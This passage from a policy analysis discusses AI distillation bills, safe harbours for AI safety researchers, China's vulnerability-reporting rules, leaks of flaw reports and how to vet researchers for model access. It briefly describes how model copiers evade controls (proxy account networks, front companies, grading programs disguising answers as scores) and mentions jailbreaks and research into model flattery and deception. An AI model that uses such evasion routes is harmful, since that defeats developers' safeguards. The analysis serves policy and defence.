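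Proposals differ on who must show whether a researcher followed the rules. Longpre and Appel would have developers refrain from legal action if there is no evidence of a breach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would require researchers to show, in a dispute, that they met the conditions. The choice carries the same risks as deciding who must prove purpose, but honest testers could use the neutral body's records as proof, which would make the auditing proposal easier on them.

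Companies can also promise protection voluntarily. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes a safe harbour for AI research that HackerOne launched in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to relax some restrictive terms and to support them against third-party claims. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so someone who tries the same jailbreak on five companies' models is covered for all of them only if all five have adopted it.

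### Research with no single flaw to report

A reporting duty borrowed from software is designed for specific, fixable defects. Transluce's policy applies its strict timetable only to flaws that are clearly undesirable, could soon give malicious people real help and have a feasible technical fix. Transluce puts most of its work, including studies of flattery, manipulation and deception, in a separate category of behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to warn the developer. Bias can also be hard to pinpoint and fix. If a model tends to suggest lower salaries for women, the evidence is a pattern across thousands of answers, and the developer may not know how to remove the bias.

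FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, so bias researchers can report their findings, but someone copying a model can also easily find something to report. If the model's reasoning failed to support its answers 14% of the time, a rival with a million of its worked answers would have about 140,000 flaws to choose from. A narrow definition of a flaw would exclude the bias researchers. Neither definition helps a group whose study finds no problem, because it has no flaw to report.

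A better rule would require researchers to report on the study whether or not it found a flaw. They would state the research question, how many answers they collected from the model, the result, and where the answers went. The university group could comply whether it found a failure rate of 14% or zero, and anyone copying the model would have to account for every answer they had collected.

Any disclosure requirement also needs an exception for material that is illegal to possess. If a model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who keeps or submits them as evidence may commit an offence. FLARE-AI checks for such material at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

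### When a report leaks

Each additional recipient of a report is another way for it to leak. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, were preparing fixes for critical flaws that researchers had found with an OpenAI model. They meant to distribute the fixes before announcing the flaws, but word got out more than six hours early, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dan Lorenc, whose company released fixed software ahead of time, wrote that one of the original researchers had told the company something was coming in PHP. The company found the flaw itself that same night.

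*Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) reports that governments and companies took websites offline and that the internet company Cloudflare saw millions of hacking attempts. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that hackers exploited 88% of the flaws they used in the first half of 2026 within 48 hours of disclosure.

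### China's 48-hour rule

The PHP leak was an accident, but someone who receives a flaw report may also want to exploit the flaw. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, researchers may not publish a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates the attack. The rules also ban sharing flaws with anyone overseas except a vendor, according to The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*.

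In the translation in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the rules only "encourage" outside researchers to report to the vendor, but the 48 hours begin once the vendor knows. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (2021), the bug-bounty specialist Katie Moussouris warned that this would also give the Chinese government a back door into foreign companies' programmes. The duty may go further in practice. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not told them about a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software that Alibaba Cloud did not make. The rules were still part of Chinese law in 2026, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* by Yin, Deng and colleagues.

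The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to the national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. Organisations with access to that database include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and an army contractor linked to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem.

The route by which reports reach the spy agency is well documented, but the evidence of what the agency does with them is mostly indirect. The emergency team's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that manufacturers aren't receiving the reports they need to make patches. At least one foreign company reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but received no reports from other researchers in return.

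Microsoft found in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more flaws unknown to the software's makers, and thought the rules were probably the cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data. A 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future found signs that the spy agency delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them, but that analysis covered an older database that the agency runs itself.

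*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, states as fact that China's spy agency exploits flaws submitted to the government. That is probably right, but nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a report made under the 48-hour rule.

The system could also help China defend itself, because security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks before a patch existed. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. They advise the United States against copying the system, because an average of nine days passed between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, which leaves a government little time for useful defensive work. They also warn that a central store of flaws would attract foreign spies.

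### Keeping techniques out of the register

A public register of AI flaws would have the same weakness. If testers had to report every technique that exposes a model's hidden reasoning, the register would list working methods for distillation. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place creates a target for attackers.

A coordination centre that sent reports to every affected developer would also have to decide whether to include the companies accused of distillation. If a jailbreak worked on both Claude and an Alibaba model, Alibaba would have a good claim to hear about it, since its users would be at risk. But Alibaba could then try the jailbreak on Claude before Anthropic had a fix. If the 2021 rules cover AI models, Alibaba would also have to tell the Chinese ministry within 48 hours.

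To check a research claim, however, an agency needs only the date, the accounts used, the number of queries and a description of what happened to the answers, not the technique. The full report could go only to developers that the centre trusts to fix the flaw, and the agency could keep a checksum of it. If a developer later denied receiving the report, the researcher could produce a copy and show that it matched the checksum.

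## Vetting researchers and excluding state-backed actors

A centre that sends flaw reports only to trusted developers chooses recipients by who they are. An exemption can do this too, either by excluding whole groups, such as companies from a particular country, or by checking each researcher before granting access. Excluding a group takes little work because nobody has to read applications, but it turns away the group's honest members and does not stop copiers outside it. Vetting can distinguish honest researchers from copiers, but someone has to do it, and so far that has usually been the AI companies.

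### Countries and persons of concern

Both main distillation bills name China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia as countries of concern. The Commerce Secretary could add others, but only from Country Group D:5, the export rules' list of countries under US arms embargoes. Iran and North Korea are on that list, but neither bill covers them unless the Secretary adds them. CyberScoop reports that the AI Cyber Defense Act names all four countries and lets the director of NIST designate particular people or organisations.

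H.R. 8283 originally authorized the State Department to add countries and required it to publish a list of attackers. The U.S. House's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) moved both roles to the Commerce Department. Members adopted the amendment by voice vote and then approved the bill, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

H.R. 8283 calls its targets "entities of concern" and the BLADE Act calls them "persons of concern", but the definitions are nearly the same. A foreign person or company qualifies in any of three ways:

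- by being located in a country of concern, or having its headquarters or ultimate parent company there
- by operating under the direction or control of such a company
- by carrying out or attempting a model extraction attack, wherever it is based

Copying the whole definition into a research exemption would be a mistake. Suppose Congress barred every person of concern from claiming the exemption. A Canadian academic who trained a small model on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, would need the exemption because the training was an extraction attack. But the attack would also make the academic a person of concern, and so ineligible. An American who did the same thing could use the exemption. A drafter who wants to exclude state-backed groups should borrow only the first two tests.

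The definition also leaves out some middlemen who supply distillers with accounts. Both bills target "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly help persons of concern get around a model's location restrictions. But officials can name a provider only if it is a person of concern too. A reseller in Singapore that sold Claude accounts to a Beijing laboratory, without acting on its instructions or extracting anything itself, would seem to fall outside the definition, though officials might argue that supplying the accounts was part of carrying out the attack.

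### American companies

Neither bill covers a US rival, because a person of concern must be foreign. Under the U.S. Senate's BLADE Act, a US person includes any citizen, permanent resident or person located in the United States, and any company organised under US law.

A Delaware company owned by a laboratory in Beijing would also be a US person. The U.S. House bill uses the term without defining it, so it's unclear whether the term covers such a company there. Setting up a Delaware company costs little more than $100, and the state doesn't ask who owns it.

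If officials traced the Delaware company's queries to Beijing, they could name the parent. The BLADE Act would then require Commerce to list subsidiaries in which the parent owns at least half. The laboratory could avoid that rule by having a friend of its founder own the company.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models. The bills would not put those firms on the list of attackers and would affect them only indirectly, by making it illegal to deal with sanctioned Chinese customers.

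### Lists and sanctions

Both bills require the government to publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. What happens to the companies on it differs:

| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Public list | Attackers from the past year, posted for up to five years | Attackers from the past year, no limit on posting |
| Entity List | A committee votes on companies identified after the first assessment | Commerce must add every company identified, including in the first assessment |
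| Related companies | Affiliates linked by at least 50% ownership | Subsidiaries at least 50% owned |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them unless he grants a waiver |

Blocking sanctions go much further than the Entity List's export restrictions, because they freeze the target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. In June, Representative Huizenga tried to add his bill to the annual defence bill through a U.S. House of Representatives amendment, which still left blocking sanctions to the President's discretion.

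FDD Action supports H.R. 8283 because it thinks sanctions would make distillation cost more than it yields. The Entity List alone probably wouldn't do that. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Zhipu was still running its campaign against Claude in the summer of 2026. By mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight company to the list over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Blocking sanctions would seriously threaten Alibaba, which raises money in New York.

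Making sanctions mandatory prevents a President from trading them away in a negotiation with Beijing, but it would also punish people for whom sanctions are plainly excessive. If Commerce identified the Canadian academic as an attacker, the BLADE Act would require the President to block the academic's American property unless he certified to Congress in writing that a waiver was in the national interest. Under H.R. 8283, he could choose not to sanction the academic. The BLADE Act could stay strict with large companies while exempting small-scale training done openly and without false credentials.

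### Evidence nobody else can check

The government would depend heavily on AI companies to identify attackers. Maldonado expects public listings to rest on the companies' disclosures rather than independently verified evidence, and warns that this could harm innocent organisations and invite legal challenges abroad.

The bills make the problem worse by forbidding Commerce to publish a company's confidential information without its express permission. A laboratory could therefore be listed because of usage records that only its accuser can release. The accuser may be a competitor, or a company whose model the laboratory has criticised. Official findings can contain errors that outsiders would notice, such as the September advisory's impossible dates for GPT-5.

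There are good reasons for some secrecy. Detailed usage records would show distillers how to avoid detection, and the government may have intelligence that supports a company's account but can't be published. Maldonado accepts this, so she asks only for a public summary of the evidence.

A summary would help a laboratory that could show it had used a named account for a safety study, but would help less if the accusation rested on a disputed link between internet addresses. An independent examiner with a security clearance could check the link and question the company's engineers. The BLADE Act provides no such examiner and no appeal of its own, so a laboratory would have to use the ordinary procedures for petitioning to be removed from the Entity List or the sanctions list, which can take years.

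If drafters denied a research exemption to anyone on the attackers list, an AI company could end a critic's protection by persuading the Commerce Department that the critic was a distiller.

### The export exception for security tools

American export controls already make a finer distinction. The Commerce Department restricts exports of software and technology for breaking into computers. When it first proposed such controls in 2015, security researchers objected that they could need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. The rules that took effect in 2022 include License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), at 15 CFR 740.22, which permits most defensive exchange without a licence.

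ACE treats recipients differently depending on where they are, whether they work for a government and why they need the material. It excludes Iran, North Korea and a few other countries entirely. It also excludes government users in a much longer list of countries, including China and Russia. There are narrow exceptions for police and computer emergency teams in a few friendlier places on that list, such as Israel and Taiwan.

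Private parties in China and Russia can receive material to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies have somewhat wider rights. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the material against a computer system without its owner's permission.

An American researcher can therefore work with a private security company in Shanghai to fix a flaw, but can't send the same attack code to a Chinese army institute. The distillation bills make no such distinction. They treat every company headquartered in China as a person of concern, although a company faces sanctions only if it carries out an attack or supplies accounts.

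An AI version of ACE could let private researchers in listed countries report flaws in American models and discuss repairs with the developers. It would not entitle them to relaxed safety filters or a model's full reasoning. The exception would have to limit how many of the model's answers a report could include, since a distiller could attach 100,000 of them. A few examples are enough to reproduce most flaws, though settling a dispute about a failure rate may take more.

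### Fronts, proxies and honest researchers abroad

ACE and the distillation bills treat front companies differently. ACE counts people acting on a government's behalf as government users, and exporters have to watch for them. Microsoft objected that this would slow cross-border security work because companies would have to consider whether each participant had government ties. Commerce kept the restriction to stop people acting for listed governments from obtaining the tools.

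An exporter can't ignore warning signs, such as a buyer who won't explain what the software is for, but doesn't have to investigate every recipient. A well-made front organization gives no warning signs. The bills leave the investigation to the government, which can name a front once it learns who controls the organization, probably after the copying has finished. Neither approach does much to stop the proxy networks in the Chinese campaigns, which hid the real customer among thousands of false ones.

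A recipient's status is also a poor guide to what it can be forced to do. A private Chinese company can qualify for help under ACE and then have to report flaws in its own products to the Chinese ministry within 48 hours. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A professor in Shanghai may intend to keep a model's answers private but be unable to refuse a state request for them.

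Most researchers in these countries have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic's check of institutions linked to adversarial states found mostly ordinary civilian science. Chinese academics also publish a lot of research on how to break and repair language models, and American developers benefit from it. It is unclear whether ACE counts these academics as government users, because its definition includes government-run research institutions and most leading Chinese universities are public.

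A better way to accommodate them is to limit what they receive. A researcher in Shanghai could send test prompts and a grading program to a neutral host, which would run them and return only the scores. The host would have to read the grading program, since it could be written to return the model's answers disguised as scores. This wouldn't suit studies in which a person has to read every answer, but it would let honest researchers do useful work without anyone having to judge whether their government would interfere with them.

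### Vetting a researcher step by step

An identity check matches a government document to the applicant, usually with a live photograph. This stops someone using a stolen card and an invented name, and it lets the vetter limit answers per person instead of per account. If each verified researcher could collect 10,000 answers, a company that wanted the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign would need 15,100 verified researchers, but a company that wanted only a single narrow ability would need one. Identity checks also exclude testers who want to stay anonymous because they fear retaliation.

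The vetter should confirm that the university or company exists and employs the applicant by contacting it at an address the applicant didn't supply. The vetter should also ask who funds the work and who else has a claim on the results. A start-up that shares a director with an AI developer may be a front for that developer. These checks catch invented institutions but not a real university acting for someone else.

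A reviewer reads the project plan and asks whether the study needs what the applicant is requesting. A university group could easily justify asking for a model's full reasoning on 1,000 questions, but an applicant who wanted it on a million would have to explain why 1,000 weren't enough. The reviewer needs to know the field, which is a bigger problem for a small agency than for an AI company.

A developer can require researchers to work through a named account or on a remote computer that records their activity. Meta does this with the Meta Content Library, a collection of public posts that academics analyse in a secure environment that restricts downloads. For an AI model, such a system would stop someone trying to copy the model from removing large quantities of answers, even if the other checks had failed. It would also let the developer watch a critic's work in progress, unless a neutral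 body kept the logs.

**Renewal.** Access expires, perhaps after a year, and the vetter compares the records with the plan before extending it. An honest postdoctoral researcher who received a login in January may join a rival developer in March and still be able to use it. Renewal is the only one of these steps that would catch this change. If each renewal took two months, the university group could lose access for a sixth of every year, so access should continue while the vetter decides.

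A copier can get past the first three steps by employing real people at a real institution with a sensible project, so a drafter should put more effort into the environment and the limit on answers than into longer application forms.

### Company programmes

Several AI companies already vet people for access that ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and a smaller group of security researchers can get more permissive models by invitation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too capable at hacking for general release, to around 50 organisations that build or defend important software.

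These programmes are meant to keep hacking tools from criminals. A rival AI company's security staff could pass the vetting honestly, because they do defend real systems, and then give the model's answers to colleagues who train the company's own models. Vetting for safety researchers would need to cover model development as well as security work.

A company that adopts a safe harbour, such as HackerOne's, doesn't have to give researchers any special access, so a researcher can have legal protection without the access a study needs. Researchers who do get special access may have to accept an agreement that forbids publication.

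NIST's draft guidance on misuse recommends both a safe harbour for outside safety researchers who act in good faith and "support and accommodations for vetted external researchers". It also suggests that developers release abilities for finding security flaws to verified organisations before unverified users. The guidance lets developers decide who counts as vetted. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends that they put the criteria in writing, so that people without an institution can qualify.

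### When vetting failed at Microsoft

The Microsoft Active Protections Program shows what can go wrong with a vetted group. Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies, under non-disclosure agreements, about flaws in its products shortly before releasing patches, so they can protect their customers sooner.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said Microsoft notified its partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7, a day before it released patches that proved incomplete. Hackers broke into more than 400 organisations, including the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

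Childs thought that someone in the programme had probably leaked the details, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a leak. The timing suggests one, but the attackers might have found the flaws themselves or learnt of them through the contest.

In August 2025, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it would no longer give code demonstrating an attack to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those partners would instead get a general written description when the patches came out.

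If a partner did leak the details, better identity checks would not have helped, because the Chinese members were real security companies with customers to protect. They were risky because they had a legal duty to their government, and Microsoft's new rule is based on that duty instead of the companies' nationality. A vetter for AI access could likewise ask who can legally compel a researcher to hand over the results.

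The new rule also limited at least a dozen Chinese companies, most of which had presumably done nothing wrong, and slowed protection for their customers. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a single offender, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement, but in 2025 it apparently couldn't identify one. Anyone who gives sensitive material to a vetted group can make leaks easier to trace by giving each member a slightly different version.

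Congress may go further than Microsoft. In July 2026 the House adopted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from signing contracts with providers that give advance notice of security flaws to entities based in countries of concern. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists it among the amendments passed together by voice vote. The ban would be simpler to enforce, but it would also penalise a provider for warning a hospital's software supplier in China.

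### The cost to independent researchers

Vetting favors researchers who belong to institutions. A professor can offer a university email address, a grant number and a department head who will confirm the project, while a self-employed tester may be more skilled but have none of these. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* finds the same preference in recent law. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities that do academic AI research from its duties on developers, but has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers.

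Preferring university applicants has some basis, because a university has a reputation to lose and can discipline its staff. But affiliation is not a very good guide to risk. A state that wants access can easily arrange for a university to apply, while a lone tester with a modest limit on how many answers they can get from the model can't do much damage.

A programme could accept other evidence from independent researchers, such as a record of confirmed flaw reports or two references from researchers it has already vetted. It could start them with a low limit and raise it after they complete a study. A determined impostor could still get through, as one hacker showed by claiming to have collected bounties from companies the same hacker was extorting. References also tend to favour people who already know vetted researchers. A low starting limit would still reduce the harm from an early mistake.

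### Who should choose the examiners

A developer that vets researchers itself can leave a persistent critic's application unanswered. Outsiders could not distinguish this from ordinary caution, particularly if the company never published its criteria.

In their 2024 safe-harbour paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies could let universities or nonprofit bodies approve researchers, and could set up an independently reviewed appeals process for researchers whose accounts they suspend. Meta has a similar approval arrangement for its Content Library, in which a research-data centre at the University of Michigan reviews the applications.

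A developer has good reasons to object to a university committee deciding which researchers to approve. The developer knows more about how distillers disguise themselves, and it bears the loss if the committee approves one. A committee whose job is to help researchers may also be too generous. But the developer loses nothing by mistakenly refusing a researcher, so it will refuse too often if it decides alone.

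An independent body could decide whether applicants met published criteria, after giving the developer perhaps 30 days to object with evidence. The body would make the final decision and publish how many applications each company had opposed. The developer could still suspend an account immediately if it saw signs of extraction, provided the body reviewed the suspension within days. Someone other than the applicants would need to fund this process, and if the AI companies did, they shouldn't be able to withdraw funding because they disliked an approval.

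### Penalties for lying in an application

Vetting produces signed statements, and a lie in one can be easier to prove than a hidden purpose. A prosecutor would only have to show that a company knowingly wrote "no commercial funder" when a rival developer was paying, not what the company was thinking when it sent its queries.

The penalty for lying on an application depends on who receives it. An applicant who knowingly makes a false statement that matters to a federal agency's decision faces up to five years in prison. If the applicant lies to a private company, prosecutors would probably have to use the wire fraud statute, which carries up to 20 years but covers only schemes to obtain money or property. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who lied to win painting work in Philadelphia, even though the government may have got the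 work it paid for, so an impostor might be guilty of wire fraud even after paying full price for access.

It is harder to say whether a model's answers are property. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that confidential business information can be property, and a model's hidden reasoning fits that description better than answers anyone can buy. A statute making it a specific offence to lie to get research access would remove the doubt. If applications went to a public body, the existing law on false statements might be enough.

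The US government could more easily impose criminal penalties on a foreign laboratory's American partners than on its staff. If the BLADE Act became law and the government blocked a Chinese laboratory's property, an American researcher who wilfully sold the laboratory a model's answers could face up to 20 years in prison under the sanctions law, regardless of what was stated in the research application.

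The most effective penalty for a company would be losing what it gained. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021. A court could likewise order a company that lied its way into a research programme to delete any model it had trained on the answers it collected there. That would work against a domestic rival, but no court can recall a model that a foreign laboratory has already released for anyone to download.

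Severe penalties can also frighten honest applicants, who may forget a small grant or not know that their funder has a stake in an AI company. The offence should require a knowing lie about something that would have changed the decision, and applicants who correct a mistake before anyone accuses them should not be punished. Losing access for a year is enough of a penalty for carelessness.
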